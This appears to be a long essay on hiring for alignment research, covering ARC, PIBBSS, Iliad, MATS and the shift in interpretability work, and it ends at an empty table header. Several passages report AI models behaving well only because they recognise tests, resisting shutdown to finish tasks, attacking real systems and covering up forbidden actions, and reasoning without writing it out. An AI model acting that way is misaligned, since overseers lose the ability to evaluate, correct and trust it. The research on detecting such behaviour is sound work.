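ARC's researchers use much of the training that agent foundations called for. Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, has a PhD in set theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Victor Lecomte worked on computational complexity at Stanford, Winer's background is in statistical physics, and Christiano's PhD is in statistical learning theory, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page. Like the people who worked on logical induction, they try to say what a reasoner should believe before a proof exists, and they spend much of their effort finding the right definition.

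The daily work now involves more calculation, though. A logician could have contributed to MIRI's research without computing an integral, whereas ARC's work uses cumulants, Hermite polynomials and sums over diagrams, which are everyday tools for a statistical physicist. ARC can also test whether its algorithm outperforms a sampler, a kind of check that MIRI's researchers rarely had. Compact proofs take patience with inequalities and a good deal of programming, and *Programs as Singularities* needs both algebraic geometry and logic, a combination very few people know.

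ARC's requirements are unusually favourable to mathematicians. ARC says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science, and that machine learning experience is a plus but not necessary. It asks MATS trainees for the mathematical level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. The theoretical route in ARC's 2025 advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, began with a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a short call and a day of interviews. The mathematician with a PhD on finite groups who had never trained a network would have a fair chance at this test. The salary range was $150,000 to $400,000 for most people, close to Goodfire's.

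Most people first join ARC as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. In 2025 ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to between a third and a half of its visitors, and was likely to make a direct offer only to someone with an established research record. The visit gives a theorist time to show what she can do, which a coding test would not, but she has to be able to spend that time in Berkeley without a guaranteed job at the end.

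ARC has also hired irregularly, pausing in January 2024 and again in April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project partly funded the 2026 paper on random networks. ARC has also started paying for some mathematics without creating jobs. It launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithm for random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

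ARC had four permanent staff when it advertised in 2025. In September 2026, its *Full-time researchers* page listed five people, including Christiano. He expects ARC to grow rapidly and to open another hiring round for researchers within months, but the two posts he advertised on his return were for a chief of staff and an engineer to automate ARC's research.

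## How PIBBSS, Iliad and MATS bring scientists in

ARC uses its ten-week visits partly to test whether people from other fields can do its kind of research. Many employers leave this testing to separate training programmes. The programme matches each scientist it accepts with a mentor, and she spends a few weeks or months on a project, usually on a modest stipend. Then she has to find a job or a grant, or go back to academia.

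PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from fields especially far from computer science. Nora Ammann and a colleague, TJ, founded it in 2021. It now calls itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but its fellowship keeps the old name.

### Army ants and free energy

PIBBSS started from the idea that people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, such as neuroscientists, ecologists and economists, know things that could help make AI safe. In 2023, Matthew Lutz drew on his research on army ants to look for abilities that a group of language models might have but a single, more powerful model might lack. But one fellow told Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran the fellowship that year, that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer directly to artificial networks, and that some might be of no use in interpretability.

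PIBBSS took 20 fellows in its first summer, 2022, and paid them $3,000 a month. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, and four from neuroscience and cognitive science. The rest were mostly biologists and economists, and PIBBSS didn't list mathematics among their fields. There were 18 fellows in 2023 and 12 in 2024, and PIBBSS planned for about 20 in each of its two 2026 cohorts. Fellows with little research experience had struggled in 2022, and by 2023 the typical fellow was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc.

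Some of the projects used the same mathematics as the newer alignment programmes. In 2023 Guillaume Corlouer simulated gradient descent on singular models with one or two parameters to test whether it behaves as singular learning theory predicts. It did when it moved from a regular region into a singular one, but it also seemed to get stuck in some singular regions, which was harder to reconcile with the theory.

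A year later Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, worked on Watanabe's formula for the free energy. According to PIBBSS, he derived further terms, including the constant term, which can matter when data are limited. In the earlier example of two competing solutions, a difference of 10 between their constant terms in favour of the simpler solution would delay the switch from about 117,000 examples to about 128,000.

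Liokumovich also extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice of starting beliefs that doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of a matrix that measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters. For the model w₁w₂x, that determinant is zero everywhere because one can always change w₁ and w₂ together without changing the function, so the ordinary definition gives no usable prior.

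In the same cohort, Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied which SAE features occur together. He found that a few combinations were far more common than if features were independent. This is relevant to whether SAEs find the right features, because they can merge two that always occur together.

PIBBSS also supported some agent foundations work while MIRI was withdrawing from the field, but a summer stipend for one decision theorist did little to make up for the loss of a team's salaries. The theorist, Martín Soto, spent the summer of 2023 on an algorithm for agents that choose their policy before working out certain logical facts. The algorithm had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. His mentor, Abram Demski, gave him a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment.

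### Getting in, and what comes next

PIBBSS asked applicants to its Cape Town fellowship, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027, for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words by 20 July. Applicants who pass this stage don't need to have a project already, because they develop a proposal and find a mentor during the interviews. They should hear the result by mid-September. The summer fellowship in London had a longer gap between its mid-January deadline and its June start, according to PrincInt. It paid $4,000 a month plus housing support, while the Cape Town fellowship pays $3,000 and provides accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight.

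PIBBSS said in an earlier description of its selection process that it had raised its standards as applications grew, keeping the number of people who passed the first stage the same for two years. The share who passed must therefore have fallen, though PIBBSS gave no acceptance rate. Its reviewers read CVs and letters, then judged candidates partly on research proposals, which should suit a mathematician better than a timed programming test.

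Fellows present their work at a closing symposium and then have to arrange their own next step. Several have returned to universities. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who finished a computer science PhD before joining the 2024 cohort, became a postdoc at Oxford. Liokumovich kept his professorship and hoped to direct his students and postdocs towards singular learning theory. The fellowship didn't create a job for him, but he didn't need one in alignment to contribute, and a professor who brings students with him may help a small field more than one extra employee would.

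PIBBSS set up its affiliate programme to support people for longer. In autumn 2023 it offered $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year, and expected to take two to six people. It hoped to offer permanent positions eventually. Affiliates needed a record of excellent research, and PIBBSS found many of them by word of mouth. The stipend later rose to between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, but by March 2026 PrincInt was no longer actively enrolling new affiliates, according to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program*.

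The affiliate programme may have provided more research time than the summer fellowship, although it had fewer people. Twenty fellows working for three months do 60 months of research. Six affiliates, the number PIBBSS had when it appealed for donations in 2024, would do 72 months if they all worked full time for a year. A long pause in affiliate enrolment could therefore reduce research time more than cancelling a summer fellowship.

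PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, have since advertised two-year postdoctoral positions that pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The topics include the renormalization group, a method physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. These positions suit mathematicians and physicists unusually well.

PIBBSS's finances have been precarious. It dropped the closing retreat in 2024 to save money, and couldn't officially open the 2025 fellowship until it had confirmed funding. Gavin Leech, a former volunteer on its admissions team, wrote that it usually had less than a year's funding, although its approach depends on a few unlikely successes that come much later.

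### How Simplex's founders got there

Adam Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate after more than a decade in neuroscience. PIBBSS had noticed that senior people from theoretical fields often lacked machine-learning engineering experience, so it paired them with engineers. Its research director, Lucas Teixeira, had been a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI company. PIBBSS claims that this help significantly improved the quality and output of Shai's experiments, which led to the 2024 paper on belief states in transformers. PIBBSS also ran a workshop on the physics of information in March 2024 and a hackathon on computational mechanics that June.

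The theoretical physicist Paul Riechers came in through MATS. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in computer science who was on PIBBSS's board and directed strategy at Timaeus, played a large part in bringing him to alignment. PIBBSS also credits Gietelink Oldenziel with finding Daniel Murfet, and so with starting developmental interpretability. Computational mechanics and singular learning theory would not have seemed obvious fields to recruit from a few years earlier. Even if PIBBSS is being generous to its own board member, both reached alignment partly because one person went looking for academics.

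Shai and Riechers then founded Simplex and began training others. MATS lists both as mentors, and their group accepts people with a PhD in any field or with experience in software or machine learning. According to an earlier MATS description of the group, the two teach trainees the theory in person at the start and then hold weekly meetings. Piotrowski worked with them on attention heads while he was at MATS, which had previously trained one of the founders.

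Unlike most applicants, Shai and Riechers had years of research experience and a mathematical theory that nobody had yet tried on transformers. PIBBSS and MATS gave them temporary support, but the lasting posts at Simplex exist because the Astera Institute pays for them. A fellow who does equally good work but doesn't find a similarly wealthy backer may have to return to her old field.

### Iliad's programmes for mathematicians

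Iliad, which promotes mathematical research on alignment, ran a research residency with PIBBSS in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was for people with a PhD or equivalent experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Residents received between $6,000 and $15,000 for the six weeks, depending on seniority, which was considerably more per week than the fellowship paid. They were supposed to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders such as Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute. Iliad aimed to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding for each project.

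PIBBSS's announcement listed 35 topics and marked 20 as more developed, some with existing teams to join. Those 20 included computational mechanics, heuristic arguments, and simplicity and degeneracy, which are central to singular learning theory. The unmarked topics included "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" and "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection", which covers MIRI's old problem of how a system can trust its successor. A resident could choose one of these but would have to develop more of the direction herself, and six weeks isn't long to define a problem in agent foundations and persuade a funder that it matters.

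Iliad soon replaced the residency with two programmes. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, the Iliad Intensive is a month-long taught course on subjects from learning theory and interpretability to agent foundations, planned to run in April, June and August 2026. Iliad selects people for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and pays for their travel and housing. The Iliad Fellowship, run with PrincInt, offers three months of mentored research. Doing well in the Intensive can help applicants get into the Fellowship.

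This would probably be the best route for the mathematician with a PhD on finite groups who has never trained a neural network. She could take the course in April, start the fellowship in June and have some alignment research to show employers by September. But she still wouldn't have a job. The longer fellowship would give her more time to produce results, but it doesn't guarantee funding for the next stage.

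### MATS as a route for theorists

Applying to MATS can take more than 20 hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) lists the hours one unsuccessful applicant spent: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS also required two references.

The same person applied to another mentoring programme, SPAR, which accepted around 18% of applicants in that round. The applicant was rejected from every project by email, but two mentors who had held interviews were surprised and got in touch. After a conversation with the organisers, the applicant joined the programme. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a rejection doesn't always mean the mentor said no.

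MATS is better suited to people who want to join an existing line of research than to those who want to start a new one. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, made this point when he gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024. He wrote that MATS chose trainees to fit the preferences of established mentors. He also thought its ten weeks, even with an optional four-month extension, were too short to develop Connectors, who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research, and that 12 to 24 months would be ideal. PIBBSS's affiliateships came closer to that length, so it is a greater loss that PrincInt stopped enrolling affiliates.

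Kidd also estimated that about half of the technical research MATS supported was basic research and about half was applied work such as oversight and control. He counted interpretability, agent foundations and evaluations (tests of what models can do) as basic research. Interpretability therefore can't have made up much more than half of the technical research, and theory must have made up less than half because it shared the category with two popular experimental fields. The estimate doesn't show whether theorists gained or lost places, because the share of basic research would stay the same if interpretability grew from one cohort to the next at the expense of agent foundations.

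He worried that something similar might happen at PIBBSS. He thought large funders had moved away from both agent foundations and interpretability. PIBBSS seemed to him to be turning from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability, which he thought would be a mistake. His concern has some support, since PIBBSS reported more work on current AI systems in its 2024 fellowship and wanted a better balance in future cohorts. Iliad's courses emphasize theory and may have restored some of that balance.

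### What 73 alumni can tell us

PrincInt's *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration* states that 73 alumni have found places in government, AI safety labs and universities. That may be nearly everyone who had taken part by early 2026, including people who were already at universities and went back to them. PIBBSS had 50 fellows in its first three cohorts, and a fourth of about 20 would bring the total to about 70, or a little more with the affiliates. PrincInt doesn't separate the alignment jobs from the rest, and its named examples range from Jan Kirchner, a former neuroscientist now at Anthropic, to a philosophy professor and a law professor.

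The organisers' estimates of their own influence are more candid but not much more conclusive. PIBBSS believed that it had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows in 2022, largely because many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Learning about AI risk does not mean that they went on to get jobs in the field. Ammann and Nešić thought that the 2023 fellowship moved more people into the field, but those fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, so they might have done better even if the programme had not changed.

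There is no evidence of what the participants would have done without a place. PIBBSS could find out by choosing at random among applicants it thought equally good and following both those accepted and those rejected. Suppose it had 40 such applicants for 20 places, and two years later 12 of the fellows and 9 of the others were working on alignment. The programme's effect would be about three people, although a list of successful alumni would show 12. A difference of three could easily be due to chance. If the percentages stayed the same, each group would need nearly 90 people for the difference to reach two standard errors, so PIBBSS would have to combine more than four cohorts of that size.

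Such an experiment would measure the effect on applicants, which can differ from the effect on the number of posts. If PIBBSS helps a neuroscientist get a job at Anthropic that would otherwise have gone to a software engineer, the neuroscientist gains but the number of posts stays the same. Simplex is a better example of new posts being created, because Astera might not have paid for that research if Shai and Riechers had stayed in their old fields. But PIBBSS and MATS can both fairly count Simplex among their successes, so adding up the two programmes' results would count the same jobs twice.

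## Why interpretability hiring rose and shifted between 2022 and 2026

The number of interpretability jobs depends on what companies and investors expect from the research, while programmes such as MATS and PIBBSS help decide who gets those jobs. Expectations rose quickly after 2023, mostly because of one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and changed when researchers compared SAEs with much simpler tools. AI systems have since begun to do some of the work that employers used to hire people for.

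### Thirty million features

In 2022, nobody could separate the features that a real language model stores in superposition. In 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable features. Anthropic then applied the method to its commercial models and found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When it amplified one of these features, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations.

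Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used these results to argue for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He bet that researchers would be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but feared that such models could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic was therefore "doubling down", and aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei advertised the company's job openings, urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and encouraged scientists in other fields, especially neuroscientists, to switch to it.

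Amodei also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million already found would be about 3% of them. He had a commercial motive too, since Anthropic hoped interpretability would win it customers in industries that need explanations.

Engineers gained most from the SAE boom. In an early update, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. According to Wiblin, making SAEs for the Gemma 2 models alone took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3. A mathematician could suggest a better SAE but would probably need someone else to build it.

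### Goodfire raises $207 million

Goodfire's funding rounds show when investors became interested in interpretability. In August 2024 the company raised $7 million, partly to expand its engineering and research team (01net, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*). Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. The next round, in April 2025, raised $50 million and was led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). A third round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

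The three rounds total $207 million, about 28 times what MIRI spent in 2020. If Goodfire spent it all on researchers' salaries, that would pay for 690 researcher-years at $300,000 a year, the middle of the company's advertised salary range.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, hired interpretability researchers and also provided part of Goodfire's funding. In a statement in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), he called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable. He published his essay the same month. Because the hiring and the funding reflected one company's opinion, they are weaker evidence of a general change of mind than hiring by two unconnected employers would have been.

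Goodfire was selling a platform for understanding, changing and monitoring AI models. It said it had halved one language model's rate of made-up answers and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining another company's model. Such products need a lot of engineering. But Goodfire also promised to keep funding basic research, and the new money may be one reason its 2026 job advertisement was open to people from other sciences.

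### The test that SAEs lost

By the time Goodfire raised its $150 million, Google DeepMind had already lost some of its enthusiasm for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there reasoned that if SAEs found the concepts a model really uses, the SAEs should help with some task people already cared about. In a test reported in 2025, they tried using SAEs to detect requests for harmful help, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

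The SAE probe was compared with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. A linear probe computes w·a + b from a list of activations a and labels the request harmful if the result is high enough. The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probe to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

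They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with one of four jailbreaks added. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

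The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The probe's performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, because the SAE had discarded some of the information the probe needed.

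Even a perfect SAE might have done worse than the linear probe if the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. Suppose the best direction for detecting it is an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular features. Each contributes 0.1 to a direction of length 1, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. Any 20 of them make up a part of that direction with length √(20 × 0.1²), or about 0.45, which is also the highest cosine similarity to the best direction that a probe limited to those 20 can reach. The linear probe has no such limit. Smith and colleagues considered this kind of explanation, along with several faults that better SAEs might fix, and couldn't tell which was right.

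The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so they removed this clue before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have relied on question marks.

But other results pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting misleading patterns in data. They had hoped for a different result, but according to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, promising findings for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies weren't independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

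Google DeepMind's team responded by giving basic SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to this research, but thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

This took away some work that suited mathematicians. For example, one common penalty for training SAEs depends on the average number of features active at once. If each of ten features is active on 10% of tokens, the average is one. If one feature is active on every token and the other nine never are, the average is still one, so the penalty is the same, even though features that are nearly always active are often impossible to interpret. The sum of the squared frequencies is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a penalty based on it discourages over-active features. Smith and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind removed most of them with only a small loss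 of accuracy. But an employer has little reason to pay for a better SAE if logistic regression is already good enough for the task.

### Simple tools first

Besides changing his mind about SAEs, Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, and that he now thought the field had a high chance of being a medium-sized success. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and check its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Nanda invited other researchers to do the same.

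Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team there subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods.

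Sometimes no mathematics is needed. Another research group had reported that AI models resisted shutdown while solving mathematical problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning. They resisted because shutdown would have left the problems unfinished, and they stopped resisting when he told them that another AI would finish the work. Nanda admitted to Wiblin that this was slightly embarrassing for the more sophisticated techniques.

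The rule on Nanda's team is to start with prompts, probes and written reasoning, and to design a new method only after these have failed. This favours the quick experimenters whom MATS calls Iterators, whether they trained as physicists or programmers. For people whose main strength is inventing new mathematics, that skill becomes useful only after the simple tools fail. Nanda also allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and using a proxy task to check whether it produced anything useful.

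His team later thought it had learned little from its first six months of SAE research, because it had measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and nobody knew what a given error meant in practice. A critic might say that a science without a theory often has this problem, and that the answer is a better theory.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued, roughly, that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who fund only plans with a clear payoff within ten years would have turned both down. The commenter added that most of the field seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence, which MIRI had at least attempted. Others replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that several small reductions in risk could add up to a large one. *The pragmatic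 interpretability trap* also criticizes judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure of safety.

### Those who still want the whole mechanism

An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, gave the fullest defence of the old goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. It compares using simple tools to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each printout gives a little information, some of it misleading, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Future AI systems may also differ greatly from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

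The essay also claims measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or at least 1,600 channels in total. OpenAI's newer circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. However, OpenAI found these circuits in new models trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can simplify an existing model as much. According to the essay, though, every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

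A commenter doubted that "full understanding" of a model made sense as a goal. No human can remember everything a large model has learned. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can also compensate. If "full understanding" means a fairly reliable answer to a specific question, the commenter saw little difference between that goal and the pragmatic approach.

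I think another commenter gave a better reason to continue some of the ambitious work. When engineers use a simple probe to decide how to train a model, they reward the model for hiding whatever the probe detects. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to fix the cause instead. The pragmatic tools could become less useful as people rely on them more, though this doesn't mean complete understanding is achievable.

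Theorists have more to gain if this view prevails. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* lists singular learning theory and computational mechanics among its promising directions. A mathematician in the comments was already trying to use sheaves, which describe how local information fits together, to study whether explanations that hold for small sets of data must combine into a global one. But OpenAI's own contribution was largely training unusual models, which is a job for machine-learning engineers.

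### Back to neurons, and to current models

In 2026 some researchers returned to studying individual neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. If this holds generally, a team can skip training an SAE, which takes a lot of compute.

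In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire used modern AI tools to estimate that about 70% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model, had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars may be detecting pointed shapes. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

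He examined a random sample of 500 neurons, so the sampling error in his figure is probably no more than four percentage points. How generously he judged what counts as one meaning matters more, because a vague enough description can cover almost any set of examples. Nanda objected that even well-understood neurons could do something unexpected in combination. Nobody yet knows whether the approach works on the largest models.

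Investors and companies have to act before that is settled. OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An acquisition would mostly move existing jobs to a new employer, and would leave applicants with one fewer independent company.

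Anthropic has moved closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had spent most of its history trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models think at other levels of detail.

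Lindsey's reasons come from recent models. Safety researchers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may soon have to look at the activations instead. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability.

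Anthropic has found more uses for interpretability researchers, so none of this is comparable to MIRI's withdrawal in 2024. But a mathematician who joined to find the right decomposition of a network may now spend her time on monitoring and investigations, which favor people who can quickly test an idea on a very large model. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect problems, which never strictly required a complete decomposition, so Anthropic can still pursue it with a different method.

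Shorter forecasts for AI progress add to the pressure for quick results. In November 2026, *AI #193*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reported that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders that AI might "imminently" cause what the company's safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress. An employer who believes this has little use for a theory that will take ten years. MIRI's leaders stopped funding agent foundations for much the same reason, though few interpretability teams existed then to be affected.

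### More applicants than posts

Employers rarely publish how many applications they receive, so there is little direct evidence of how competitive these jobs are. The best figure is SPAR's acceptance rate of around 18%, but it covers several kinds of safety research and is for a training programme rather than a job.

In 2025 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, while Wiblin estimated that the whole field had hundreds of people. If both were right, many of the rest were students or part-timers, and some of them presumably wanted full-time jobs.

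The number of candidates can grow much faster than the number of jobs. According to Wiblin, MATS can take someone from no experience to a conference paper within a few months. A company, however, has to fund each new job and find someone to supervise it. Amodei's appeal to other scientists will have increased the number of applicants for jobs elsewhere as well as at Anthropic. Junior theorists probably suffer most, because employers find them harder to judge than programmers. Junior engineers face more competition too, but they can also look for work outside AI safety.

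### When models write the proofs

Automation could reduce the demand for mathematicians and physicists. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and the results had not been independently verified when they were released. Even when a Lean proof is valid, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

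The following month, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter report does not settle whether the proof is correct, but mathematicians were already making career decisions on the assumption that such results would continue.

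In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes colleagues who fear that their life's work no longer matters. Some senior mathematicians were leaving for AI companies, often without having thought about the dangers of advanced AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, went to OpenAI to work on safety. These are one person's observations, and mathematicians who calmly stayed in their jobs would be less noticeable.

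Commenters disagreed about what would be left for mathematicians to do. One pointed out that the major results so far had come from strong professionals who asked models to prove important things, so expertise still mattered. Another thought some number theorists and combinatorialists might lose their jobs, but doubted that most mathematicians would. Others thought mathematicians contributed mainly by inventing new concepts, and less by proving things.

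Participants in the discussion were also unsure whether alignment could use the people who left. Several considered its theoretical problems too vague or too hard, and a working mathematician who had tried some of them agreed. Participants recommended organizations such as ARC and Resolution, but these can employ only a small fraction of the world's mathematicians. One contributor had started a public collection of AI safety problems for mathematicians. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of these problems, but nobody in the discussion had yet shown that they were good.

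Automation also affects experimenters. Goodfire was already using AI agents for interpretability research in 2025, and Cammarata's new estimate depended on AI tools. A junior employee who would once have labelled neurons by hand or written code for standard experiments now competes with software. However, AI's skill at proofs may not carry over to safety research. In *AI #194*, thezvi reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks.

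The people most likely to gain are those who can choose good research questions and recognise when an answer is wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a paid residency for senior people from other fields, including professors in quantitative disciplines. The residency didn't require any background in machine learning, whereas Anthropic's 2026 advertisement for an interpretability scientist had required Python. Anthropic explained that as models improve, AI research depends more and more on the ability to set a research agenda and judge what is worth doing.

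The residency lasts six weeks to six months and pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, so a resident could earn about $40,000 to $250,000. Evan Hubinger, one of the possible mentors, used to work at MIRI. Anthropic asks residents for a record of leadership, which a new PhD in algebra would lack, but a tenured algebra professor could now join temporarily without ever having trained a neural network. Anthropic hopes every resident will go on to full-time AI research, there or elsewhere, but doesn't promise a permanent post.

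## How many posts were gained, and who filled them

Anthropic's residency is a recent addition to a job market that nobody has measured precisely. In the broadest attempt, from September 2025, a researcher estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE), up from about 300 in 2022. One FTE is a full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. The researcher used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each.

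The resulting table lists MIRI with 10 FTE in agent foundations and a closing date of 2024. A separate table of non-technical organisations lists it with 5 FTE in advocacy from 2024 onwards. Ten is the best available figure for the posts that disappeared, but it is a round number, and the first table has no other figure for any year since MIRI's founding in 2000. The advocacy figure looks too low for an institute that was spending millions of dollars a year.

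Three other agent foundations groups were still active in 2025. Dovetail Research had 5 FTE, Orthogonal had 1, and CORAL, which works on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, had 2. MIRI's team had been larger than these three combined. A list of organisations mostly leaves out researchers who live on personal grants, as MIRI's former staff hoped to.

Interpretability was much larger, with 122 FTE in ten organisations. Anthropic had 40 of these, Goodfire had 29, and Transluce, which builds tools for explaining AI systems, had 15. University groups under David Bau and Max Tegmark had 17 between them, and Timaeus had 8. Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode Research had the other 13.

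This total is unreliable because the compiler put each organisation in a single field. All 40 of Anthropic's posts count as interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as only one of Anthropic's 13 safety teams. Google DeepMind's 30 posts and OpenAI's 15 went into other categories, so the total leaves out both companies' interpretability teams. The table also mistakenly lists Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other.

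An academic who works on technical safety objected that the compiler had counted only people at self-described AI safety organisations and had missed many others who do similar work. The compiler agreed. The omission would matter a lot in a measure of research output, but it matters less in a count of new jobs. A mathematics professor who takes up interpretability already has a job, so no alignment employer has to create one for her.

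### Ranges from the annual reviews

Arb Research's review is the third in a yearly series that sorts technical safety work by research agenda. Many entries include a rough estimate of full-time equivalent staff (FTE). In the table below, a dash means there was no separate figure.

| Research area | 2023 review | 2024 review | 2025 count | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
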